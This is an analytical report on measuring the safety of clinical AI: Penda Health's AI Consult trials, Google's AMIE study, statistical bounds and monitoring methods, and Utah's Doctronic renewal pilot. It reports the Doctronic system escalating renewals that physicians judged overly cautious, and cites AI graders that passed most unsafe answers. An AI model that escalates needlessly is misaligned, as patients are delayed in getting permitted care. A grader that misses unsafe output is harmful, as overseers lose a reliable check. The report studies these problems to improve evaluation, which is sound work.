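Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Its tool AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green light means no concern, and a yellow light offers optional advice. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but may ignore its advice.

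In 2024 Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an early version of the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found no harmful advice in the 99 cases it could assess. Penda's managers decided to try the tool more widely because of this result and because clinicians kept control of every decision.

The same tool looked less safe in a review outside the company. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). If that was the true rate, an audit of 99 cases had only about a 1 in 3,000 probability of finding none, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently,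 although the tool may also have changed between the audit and the review.

Sixty-seven of the harmful recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes, which suggests that the human check stopped fewer than half. But in 118 cases, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their first notes after seeing the tool's advice. A limit on harmful advice alone would not account for these cases.

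Korom and colleagues studied a redesigned version from January to April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 worked without it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

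Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Even with the tool, the physicians found fault with the treatment in about half of the visits. Many of these faults may have been harmless, since the count included poor patient education and missing follow-up plans.

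The raters often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't undermine the finding. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer notes, which can make the same care look better.

Penda looked for injuries through safety reports, which any staff member can file. Reviewers examined each report to see whether the tool had caused the problem, failed to warn of it, or given a warning that nobody followed. The AI group had seven reports and the other group had five, and the reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had caused harm. In three cases it failed to prevent a problem, such as a prescription for a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

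Two patients died, one in each group, and the software had generated red alerts for both. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without access to the alerts. The other was a baby with low blood oxygen, whose clinician may not have seen the alerts because the display was unreliable early in the rollout. Like other voluntary incident reports, reports of these deaths can help a clinic fix specific faults but can't be used to calculate a harm rate.

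Penda also called patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

### The randomised trial of AI Consult

A larger study of patients' outcomes followed at once. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants called the patients after three and 14 days without knowing which were in the AI group, and six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures.

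Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

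The abstract says that the tool "was safe", but the discussion says that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety, and that the trial had no non-inferiority or safety framework set in advance. Under the Swedish margin of 1.2, AI Consult would pass on the adjusted analysis, which had an upper limit of 1.08. It would fail on the raw figures, in which failure was 8% more common with AI and the upper limit was at least 1.4. The adjusted analysis is better because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. Even so, researchers who could choose the margin and the method afterwards could reach either verdict.

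The trial did have an independent safety board, which reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend a halt. Staff had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours. There were 33 serious events, including six deaths, and the reviewers attributed none to the tool. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

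Physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 4.2% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of cases and followed it only partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions about the advice were unjustified. Patients may have done no better partly because clinicians often didn't fully follow good advice.

### When to stop a conversation with AMIE

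Google's AMIE is a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit, and the clinician received a transcript and summary. The study excluded patients who needed emergency care, were known to be pregnant or were seeking mental health care.

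A supervising physician watched every conversation live. The researchers told supervisors to interrupt if there was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else, if the AI made the patient very distressed, if the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the researchers paused recruitment until staff had read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked.

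The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but that could still occur if 3% of conversations needed stopping in the long run. The result also covers two versions of the system, because the researchers switched to a faster Google model after 50 patients when responses were slow.

The count of stops is a poor substitute for a harm rate. It would include a chat that ended because a bored patient asked to leave, and it may miss a dangerous gap in the advice. Three times, a supervisor spoke to the patient without stopping the chat, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. If AMIE had left out the advice on emergency care, a physician grading its answers might well have counted an error of omission.

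The design was sound as a first step, because the supervisor could correct errors straight after the chat and each patient was due to see a clinician within days. But the four criteria define only when a supervisor should step in for an individual patient, not how rarely this must happen before a hospital can withdraw the supervisor.

### Who set the limits and what they counted

| Study | Limit or rule set in advance | Who set it | Reason given | What it counted |
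|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 85% sensitivity as the target, 75% as the floor | Researchers, with advice from the FDA | Regulatory requirements and expected enrolment | Disease missed on images |
| Swedish mammography | Less than 20% more interval cancers | Researchers | None in the abstract | Cancers found between screenings |
| AI Consult, first study | No maximum rate | – | – | Errors in records |
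| AI Consult, randomised trial | No maximum rate; a board could recommend a halt | Researchers | Clinicians kept control of decisions | Treatment failure |
| AMIE | Four reasons to stop a conversation | Researchers | Safety of the patient in the chat | Conversations stopped |

The IDx-DR targets had the most outside scrutiny, because the company needed the FDA's approval. The Swedish trial came closest to setting a limit on measured injury, since an interval cancer is a serious illness that someone already has. IDx-DR's trial measured a reasonable stand-in for injury, because untreated retinopathy is known to cause blindness and early treatment helps prevent it.

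Errors in a written record are a less reliable measure of harm to patients. In Nairobi, AI Consult clearly improved the records in both studies, but patients' outcomes did not clearly improve in the randomised trial. A developer could therefore meet a limit on rated errors without making patients safer.

None of these studies set its limit by calculating how many injuries the limit would permit, although researchers could try to do so. The Swedish trial's margin allows about 350 additional interval cancers per million women screened. If earlier detection would have saved one in ten of those women (an invented figure), the margin allows 35 more deaths. A health service could then ask whether the radiologists' time saved would prevent more than 35 deaths if used elsewhere.

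## How many cases it takes to show that harm is rare

The audit of AI Consult found no harmful advice in 99 cases, and supervisors stopped none of AMIE's 100 conversations. Both results are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Researchers need many more cases to show that the rate is lower than that, and more still if reviewers miss some errors or the errors cluster.

### The rule of three

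Suppose a system gives harmful advice in a share p of cases. Each case then has a 1 − p chance of being harmless. If the cases are independent, the chance that n in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the harm rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

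p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the reports included a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of that injury still ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the study.

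Once a harmful case appears, researchers need a more general calculation, such as the Clopper-Pearson method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) discusses for AI outputs. This method finds the harm rate at which researchers would have only a 5% chance of seeing so few harmful cases.

| Cases reviewed | Limit if none is harmful | If 1 is | If 2 are | If 3 are |
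|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% | 0.77% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.047% | 0.063% | 0.078% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% | 0.026% |

These are one-sided limits, which put the whole 5% chance of error on the high side. The usual 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit after a test of n cases that finds no harm is about 3.7 / n.

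To show that a system meets the 0.05% ceiling from the earlier example, a developer needs about 6,000 cases with no severe error. A system with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the limit, would still have a 45% chance of failing that test by making at least one severe error. With 15,600 cases, the developer could allow up to three severe errors, and the same system would pass 93% of the time.

When harm is rare, a small test that finds no harmful answers also does little to distinguish a safe system from a more dangerous one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a test of 520 prompts. A system with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful answers as one with a rate of 1%. But a system with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance of giving none, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance.

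### Errors that reviewers miss

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two things about any report of zero harm: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three takes account only of the number of patients. If reviewers catch a share s of the harmful cases, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If physicians catch 60% of harmful answers, a review of 1,000 answers that finds no harm gives an upper limit of 0.5% instead of 0.3%. If a hospital relies on staff incident reports that capture 5% of injuries, even 10,000 patients without a report give an upper limit of 0.6%.

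AI graders can be much worse than this. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of advice on children's health in which AI graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. If a grader catches 11% of unsafe answers, 1,000 clean results give an upper limit of 2.7% on the rate of unsafe answers, and if it catches none, they give no limit. In another study the paper cites, AI graders could barely distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, so a clean result may be least reliable for errors of omission.

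A hospital can estimate s, the share of harmful errors that reviewers catch, by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, but with so few planted errors the true share could plausibly be as low as 72%. If reviewers find no harm in 1,000 cases, using 72% gives an upper limit of 0.42% on the rate of harmful advice.

Only reviewed cases count towards n. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations and an AI grader flags 2,000 of them. Physicians read all 2,000 and confirm that 40 are harmful. That is 0.04% of all conversations, not counting any harmful ones the grader missed. If the physicians also read a random 1,000 of the other 98,000 and find no harmful ones, up to 0.3% of the 98,000, or 294 conversations, could still be harmful. The upper limit for the whole set is about 334 in 100,000, roughly eight times the confirmed rate. Abou Mrad and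 colleagues recommend this kind of random check, done by physicians who don't know which conversations the grader flagged.

### Errors that cluster

The rule of three also assumes that one case reveals nothing about the next. Like NOHARM's eleven versions of each case, ten answers to the same patient count for less than ten independent ones. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

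where m is the number of answers per patient and r is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. If 100 patients each get ten answers and r is 0.5, the 1,000 answers are worth about 182 independent ones. A clean result then gives a limit of 1.6%, not 0.3%.

An overall limit can also hide errors concentrated in one drug or condition, as in the kidney-failure example. Suppose a drug comes up in 1% of cases. A random test of 1,000 cases includes about ten involving it. Even if all ten answers are safe, the system could give harmful advice about that drug up to 26% of the time.

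Developers can deal with this by testing each dangerous topic separately. About 300 cases without harmful advice give an upper limit of 1% on its rate for one topic, so 20 topics take 6,000 cases. But the developer shouldn't average the 20 limits to get an overall figure. If the topics are equally common, the average is 1%, while the 6,000 cases together support a limit of 0.05%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious limits makes the result more pessimistic than a 5% chance of error requires.

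Well-chosen cases can also expose a fault with few tests. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a test provokes harm from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. A single clean result on it provides as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts for deciding whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Such a test is a good way to check whether a known danger remains, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary patients would encounter that danger.

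### Showing that AI is no worse than clinicians

A comparison with clinicians needs more cases than a test against a fixed ceiling, because both harm rates are uncertain. The number of cases in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + c(1 − c)] / (M − (a − c))²

Here, a is the AI system's expected harm rate, c is the clinicians', and M is the non-inferiority margin. The value z₁ is 1.645 if the researchers accept a 5% chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin. The value z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a system whose true rate is a.

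If both rates are 5% and the margin is one percentage point, each group needs 6.18 × 0.095 / 0.0001, or about 5,900 cases. With the usual 95% interval instead, each group needs about 7,500.

| Rate in both groups | Margin | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 percentage point | 5,900 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 23,500 |
| 0.05% | 0.05 points | 24,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 124,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. In the last two rows, the margin would allow the AI system to cause twice as much harm as clinicians, and the trial would still need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases. The Swedish mammography trial needed about 106,000 women for a similar reason.

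The number of cases needed also depends on the AI system's true rate of harmful advice. If the clinicians' rate is 5% and the system's is 4%, about 1,300 cases per group are enough for the one-point margin. If the system's rate is 5.5%, which is still within the margin, the trial needs about 24,600 per group.

Careless grading makes this kind of trial easier to pass. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) explain in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that random mistakes in recording side effects usually make two groups look more alike. Suppose the AI system's harm rate is 7% and the clinicians' is 5%, but graders catch only half the errors in each group. The measured rates are then 3.5% and 2.5%, so a system that is two percentage points worse appears to be only one point worse. Researchers should therefore measure what share of errors their graders catch before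 choosing the margin.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size before a comparison, but notes that acceptable thresholds for many measures are still undecided. The sample size can't be calculated without a margin. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA asked for advice on sample sizes in an August 2026 discussion paper.

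### Monitoring and stopping rules

After release, a health service can keep reviewing cases, but each review brings another chance of a false alarm. If the service tests each month's cases separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

A sequential probability ratio test controls the overall error rates when a service checks its results repeatedly. The service chooses an acceptable harm rate and an unacceptable one, then keeps a running score of how much better the unacceptable rate fits the cases. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.3%, a harmful case is three times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. A harmless case is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so it subtracts about 0.002, and it takes almost 550 harmless cases to offset one harmful case.

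If the service tolerates a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the higher rate, it stops the system when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.05), or 2.89. It accepts the lower rate when the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.95), or −2.25. Staff could use a table to apply the rule.

| Harmful cases so far | Stop and investigate if the latest came by case | Accept the lower rate at case |
|---|---|---|
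| 0 | – | 1,124 |
| 1 | – | 1,673 |
| 2 | – | 2,222 |
| 3 | 205 | 2,772 |
| 4 | 754 | 3,321 |
| 5 | 1,303 | 3,870 |

If the true rate is 0.3%, the test needs roughly 1,800 reviewed cases on average to reach a decision. A single test with the same error rates would need about 3,900. The time to a decision depends on how many cases physicians review. If they review only 200 of 10,000 cases a month, it takes nine months, during which about 270 patients' cases include harmful advice.

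*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied this method to 23,020 heart-bypass admissions in Massachusetts, using the same two error rates to detect at least a doubling of the odds of death. The method raised six alerts in 83 hospital-years (a hospital-year is one year at one hospital). The state's public reports had identified five cases of high mortality.

The test ends once it accepts the lower rate, so it doesn't suit permanent monitoring. If the service ignored the lower boundary and carried on, 10,000 harmless cases would bring the score down to about −20. The system could then deteriorate badly, and it would take 21 harmful cases to set off the alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart solves this problem by never letting the score fall below zero:

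new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for the latest case)

Three harmful cases close together would then be enough to reach 2.89, however long the good run before them. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a version that adjusts the points for each patient's risk. If a patient was already likely to die, a death adds less to the score and a survival subtracts more.

A CUSUM chart will eventually give a false alarm, so the service has to choose an alarm threshold. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three settings in 48 simulated runs with risk-prediction models, each with a planted change in the data. The most sensitive setting detected 41 of the changes and gave 59 false alarms. The least sensitive detected 38 and gave 11 false alarms, but its detections took about twice as long on average. Missing three more changes to avoid 48 false alarms is worthwhile if the harm is mild,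 but perhaps not if it is fatal.

Hospitals can also run these charts without human reviewers. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used them to track how often chest X-ray software reported each finding. This is much cheaper than having a doctor check every result, but a rise in the rate could mean that the software has changed or that more patients are ill.

An alarm should lead to a review of the system, the grader and the mix of patients, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend. They also caution that switching off an AI grader that blocks unsafe answers could remove a safeguard. Many hospitals do not monitor their AI closely enough to apply such a rule. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously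 for deterioration. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for monitoring after release.

### When the model changes

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. A new model may correct its predecessor's mistakes and make different ones, so 10,000 clean cases from the old version don't establish a limit of 0.03% for the new one. AMIE's researchers changed models after 50 patients, so the later version had only 50 clean conversations, and its limit is about 6% instead of the 3% for both versions combined.

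If a model is updated often, reviewers may never read enough cases of any one version to reach a low limit. If they can read 1,000 cases per version and the developer replaces the model every three months, the limit for the version in use never falls below 0.3%. A hospital may not know about a change if its tool runs on another company's model. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers can detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

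Some of the old work remains useful. The clinicians' harm rate still applies if the patients and standards of care are the same, and the reviewers' catch rate still applies if the new errors are as easy to spot as the old ones. Developers can also rerun every case that an earlier version got wrong, although this detects only faults they already know about. Coleman and Pencina suggest repeating a device's original tests at lengthening intervals, so that stable devices need less testing. For a chatbot, the schedule should start again whenever the underlying model changes.

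The most efficient check is to run both versions on the same new cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping these cases from the developers and not telling the graders which version wrote each answer. Only cases where exactly one version gives harmful advice affect the comparison. If these make up 2% of the total and are split evenly between the versions, about 1,240 cases are enough to rule out a one-percentage-point increase in the harm rate. If both versions had a harm rate of 5%, testing them on separate cases would take about 5,900 cases for each.

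The old version's clean record can also be evidence about the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when no harmful events have occurred, statisticians should use all the information they have rather than assume ignorance to seem cautious. Suppose the old version had 10,000 clean cases and the new one has 1,000. Counting the old cases in full gives an upper limit of 0.027% on the rate of harm, and ignoring them gives 0.3%. If ten old cases count as one new case, the limit is 0.15%. That discount is a judgement about how similar the versions are, so the developer should set it before the test and also publish the limit without the old cases.

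*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends recording each version of the software, setting thresholds for warnings and suspension, and planning how the hospital will restore the previous version if an update fails.

### Before release and afterwards

The table shows the fewest test cases that could support each threshold, assuming that the cases are independent, the reviewers make no mistakes and no output is harmful. The reading times assume that one physician spends five minutes on each case, a figure made up for illustration.

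| Threshold | Clean cases needed | Reading time | When developers can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours | Before release, for each dangerous topic |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours | Before release, for each dangerous topic |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours | Before release, for the overall rate |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours | Usually during supervised use |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours | Only after wide release |

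A developer could generate 30,000 simulated cases before release, but Kaur points out that test cases must resemble real ones. The resulting limit of 0.01% might not hold for real patients. Nobody can test a threshold for injuries until patients use the system. For the rarest injuries, health services would have to search patients' records for deaths and hospital admissions, since reading 300,000 conversations is impractical.

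The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Its paper on this is not guidance and had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Lenz says the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade for other devices, although earlier guidance allows it. The trade makes sense for a rare harm that reviewers can detect quickly and the hospital can stop by withdrawing the system. It makes less sense for a severe error that could occur in 1% of cases, because a developer can test for that with about 300 cases before any patient is at risk.

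## Utah's supervised prescription pilots

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew prescriptions for medicines they already take. In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, but Doctronic, the company behind the system, plans to remove that check in stages. Its contract with Utah, which the state has published, specifies who reviews the prescriptions in each phase but sets no error rate at which the system would advance to the next phase or have to stop.

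### What Doctronic may renew

The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 to let companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. The state's licensing division also signed, agreeing not to act against Doctronic for using AI to renew prescriptions as long as the company keeps to the terms.

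The system may renew 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. They include blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with records from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. It then asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or overdue blood tests. It also checks for allergies and for interactions with other drugs. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the system approves it.

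Otherwise the AI must escalate the request to a physician. It must do this when the records show a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the patient may have a complication from the drug, or the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The contract doesn't define these thresholds. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any AI renewal to one.

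A renewal can be unsafe if the patient has changed since the drug was prescribed, even though it seems safer than a new prescription because a clinician has already chosen the drug. Suppose a woman who takes the blood thinner apixaban to prevent a stroke starts taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. Renewing the apixaban without asking about other drugs would be an error of commission and could lead to serious bleeding. Leaving her without it while she waits for an appointment would be an error of omission and could lead to a stroke.

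Doctronic supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The company's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote the study. The system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while the pilot covers long-term treatment.

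### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes out | Approval rate, agreement rate, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Escalations requested by patients and pharmacists |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

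This is the plan in the signed contract, but published accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The legal commentary site Mondaq gave the same number and said that a random sample of about 10% would follow. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) gave 250 patients in total, which matches the contract.

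The threshold for moving to phase two was originally 250 patients, but the state later changed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group. In phase two, physicians still review every decision, but only after the prescription has gone out. The account with a 10% sample leaves out this phase.

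The change makes the first phase safer. Under the old rule, the system could have moved to phase two for blood thinners too after 250 patients, even if most of them took blood-pressure tablets. If the new groups match the nine classes in the contract's drug list, physicians will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advances.

### No required rate

The contract names measures for each phase but sets no figure for any of them. Doctronic has to report how often physicians agree with its system, but the contract doesn't set a minimum agreement rate for moving to phase two. It also doesn't set a number of harmful renewals that would halt the pilot. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic needs the office's approval to leave phase one.

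That discretion lets officials react to unforeseen dangers, but it also lets them decide what is good enough after seeing the results, which a limit fixed in advance would prevent. The office's own FAQ describes a stricter practice, in which a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before review loosens, and missing a benchmark keeps the tool from advancing. If the office and Doctronic have since settled on such a number, the FAQ doesn't give it.

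Some of the measures could also reward less caution. If the system escalates fewer patients, the approval rate rises and renewals get faster. Medical Economics reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal and could offer a free video visit, usually priced at $39, to patients whose requests the system didn't clear. The office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but Doctronic may save money by providing fewer free visits.

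The contract also relies on Doctronic to learn of injuries. The company must report complaints and any "adverse health outcome" it becomes aware of, and phase three includes an annual review of clinical outcomes. But the contract doesn't require anyone to call patients a few weeks after a renewal, as researchers did in Nairobi, so Doctronic might never learn that a patient bled and went to hospital.

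### The first results

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic graded the cases in which its system and the physicians disagreed, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have strong evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

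The state published figures after five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious. The following table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

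| Decision by the AI | Physician agrees | Physician disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 (wants more information) |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 (thinks it unnecessary) |

Physicians therefore agreed with about 85% of all decisions, compared with 91% for renewals alone. If the system ran without review, the 65 patients would receive a medicine that a physician was not yet ready to renew, while the 87 whose requests it escalated would wait for a physician they may not have needed. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. That is sensible while physicians can handle escalated requests quickly, but if they couldn't, some of the 87 might run out of tablets.

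### Why agreement is not a harm rate

The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board in June, arguing that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe enough to work independently. It wanted evaluators to check whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or works less well for underserved groups.

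An agreement rate can overstate a system's danger. A physician's request for a recent blood test doesn't show that the renewal would harm the patient, because the result may be normal. The physician can also be wrong. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, expert reviewers judged the system's performance superior in 36.1% of the cases where its diagnosis differed from the clinician's.

Agreement can also hide harm. The physicians in the pilot judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask the woman on apixaban about painkillers, the reviewer might see nothing wrong and approve the renewal, which would count as agreement. The College also warns that reviewers may trust the system more after approving hundreds of its recommendations.

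The agreement rate gives every disagreement the same weight, so a system with a higher rate can be the more dangerous one.

| Per 1,000 AI approvals (invented example) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Physician agrees | 910 | 980 |
| Physician disagrees | 90 | 20 |
| Harmful approvals the physician catches | 1 | 8 |
| Harmful approvals the physician misses | 1 | 4 |
| Harm rate | 0.2% | 1.2% |

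System A often renews a medicine without a routine test result that physicians would like to see. System B rarely does that, but it overlooks some drug interactions. A rule requiring 95% agreement would pass System B and reject System A, although System B's harm rate is six times as high.

Comparing the AI with a second physician helps to interpret the figure. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, demanding 99% agreement from the AI would be unreasonable. According to its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies in its health pilots to publish this comparison every quarter, along with the results that triggered each change of phase. But the AI could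 match the physicians' rate of agreement and still be less safe, for example if physicians disagree with each other over blood tests but with the AI over dangerous drug interactions.

To estimate a harm rate, the state would need physicians to grade each approval for the injury it could cause, including the approvals they agreed with. Some reviewers should have the patient's full medical record so they can spot what the AI failed to ask. Doctronic's risk grades for disagreements are a start, but they leave out the 91% of renewals on which everyone agreed.

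### What 250 cases can exclude

Even if reviewers caught every harmful renewal, 250 cases would be too few to show that such renewals are rare. By the rule of three, finding no harmful renewals among 250 approvals is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. If Doctronic later renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year without advance review, a 1.2% rate would mean 1,200 harmful renewals a year.

The original rule was weaker than the new one because it counted all patients, including those the system escalated. If the system approved 72% of 250 requests, physicians would see 180 approvals, and the upper limit would be 1.7%. By the end of phase two, they would have seen about 900 approvals, lowering the limit to 0.33%. Under the new rule, the limit is 1.2% for each group of medicines at the end of phase one.

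A group can still contain very different drugs. The contract lists about 40 medicines for the heart and blood vessels, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug. In practice, most would be for a few common drugs, and physicians might not see the system handle some of the others before phase two.

In phase three, the small sample would make harmful renewals hard to find. Suppose the system issues 2,000 renewals a month, ten of which are harmful. If physicians review a random 5% of all renewals, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten. With a 10% sample, the chance is still 35%. Physicians could find more harmful renewals by reviewing every blood thinner renewal and a smaller share of renewals for hay-fever tablets.

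Phase two may be the best opportunity to set a threshold. The state could, for example, allow no more than one severe error in the first 1,000 approvals reviewed afterwards, which would give an upper limit of about 0.5% on the severe error rate. It would then have to decide whether that is low enough for each group of drugs, since a harmful renewal of a blood thinner can kill.

### The call to suspend the pilot

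Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

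The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the office could cancel the pilot if "safety benchmarks are not met". They also invited the board to review the agreement and escalation rates with them.

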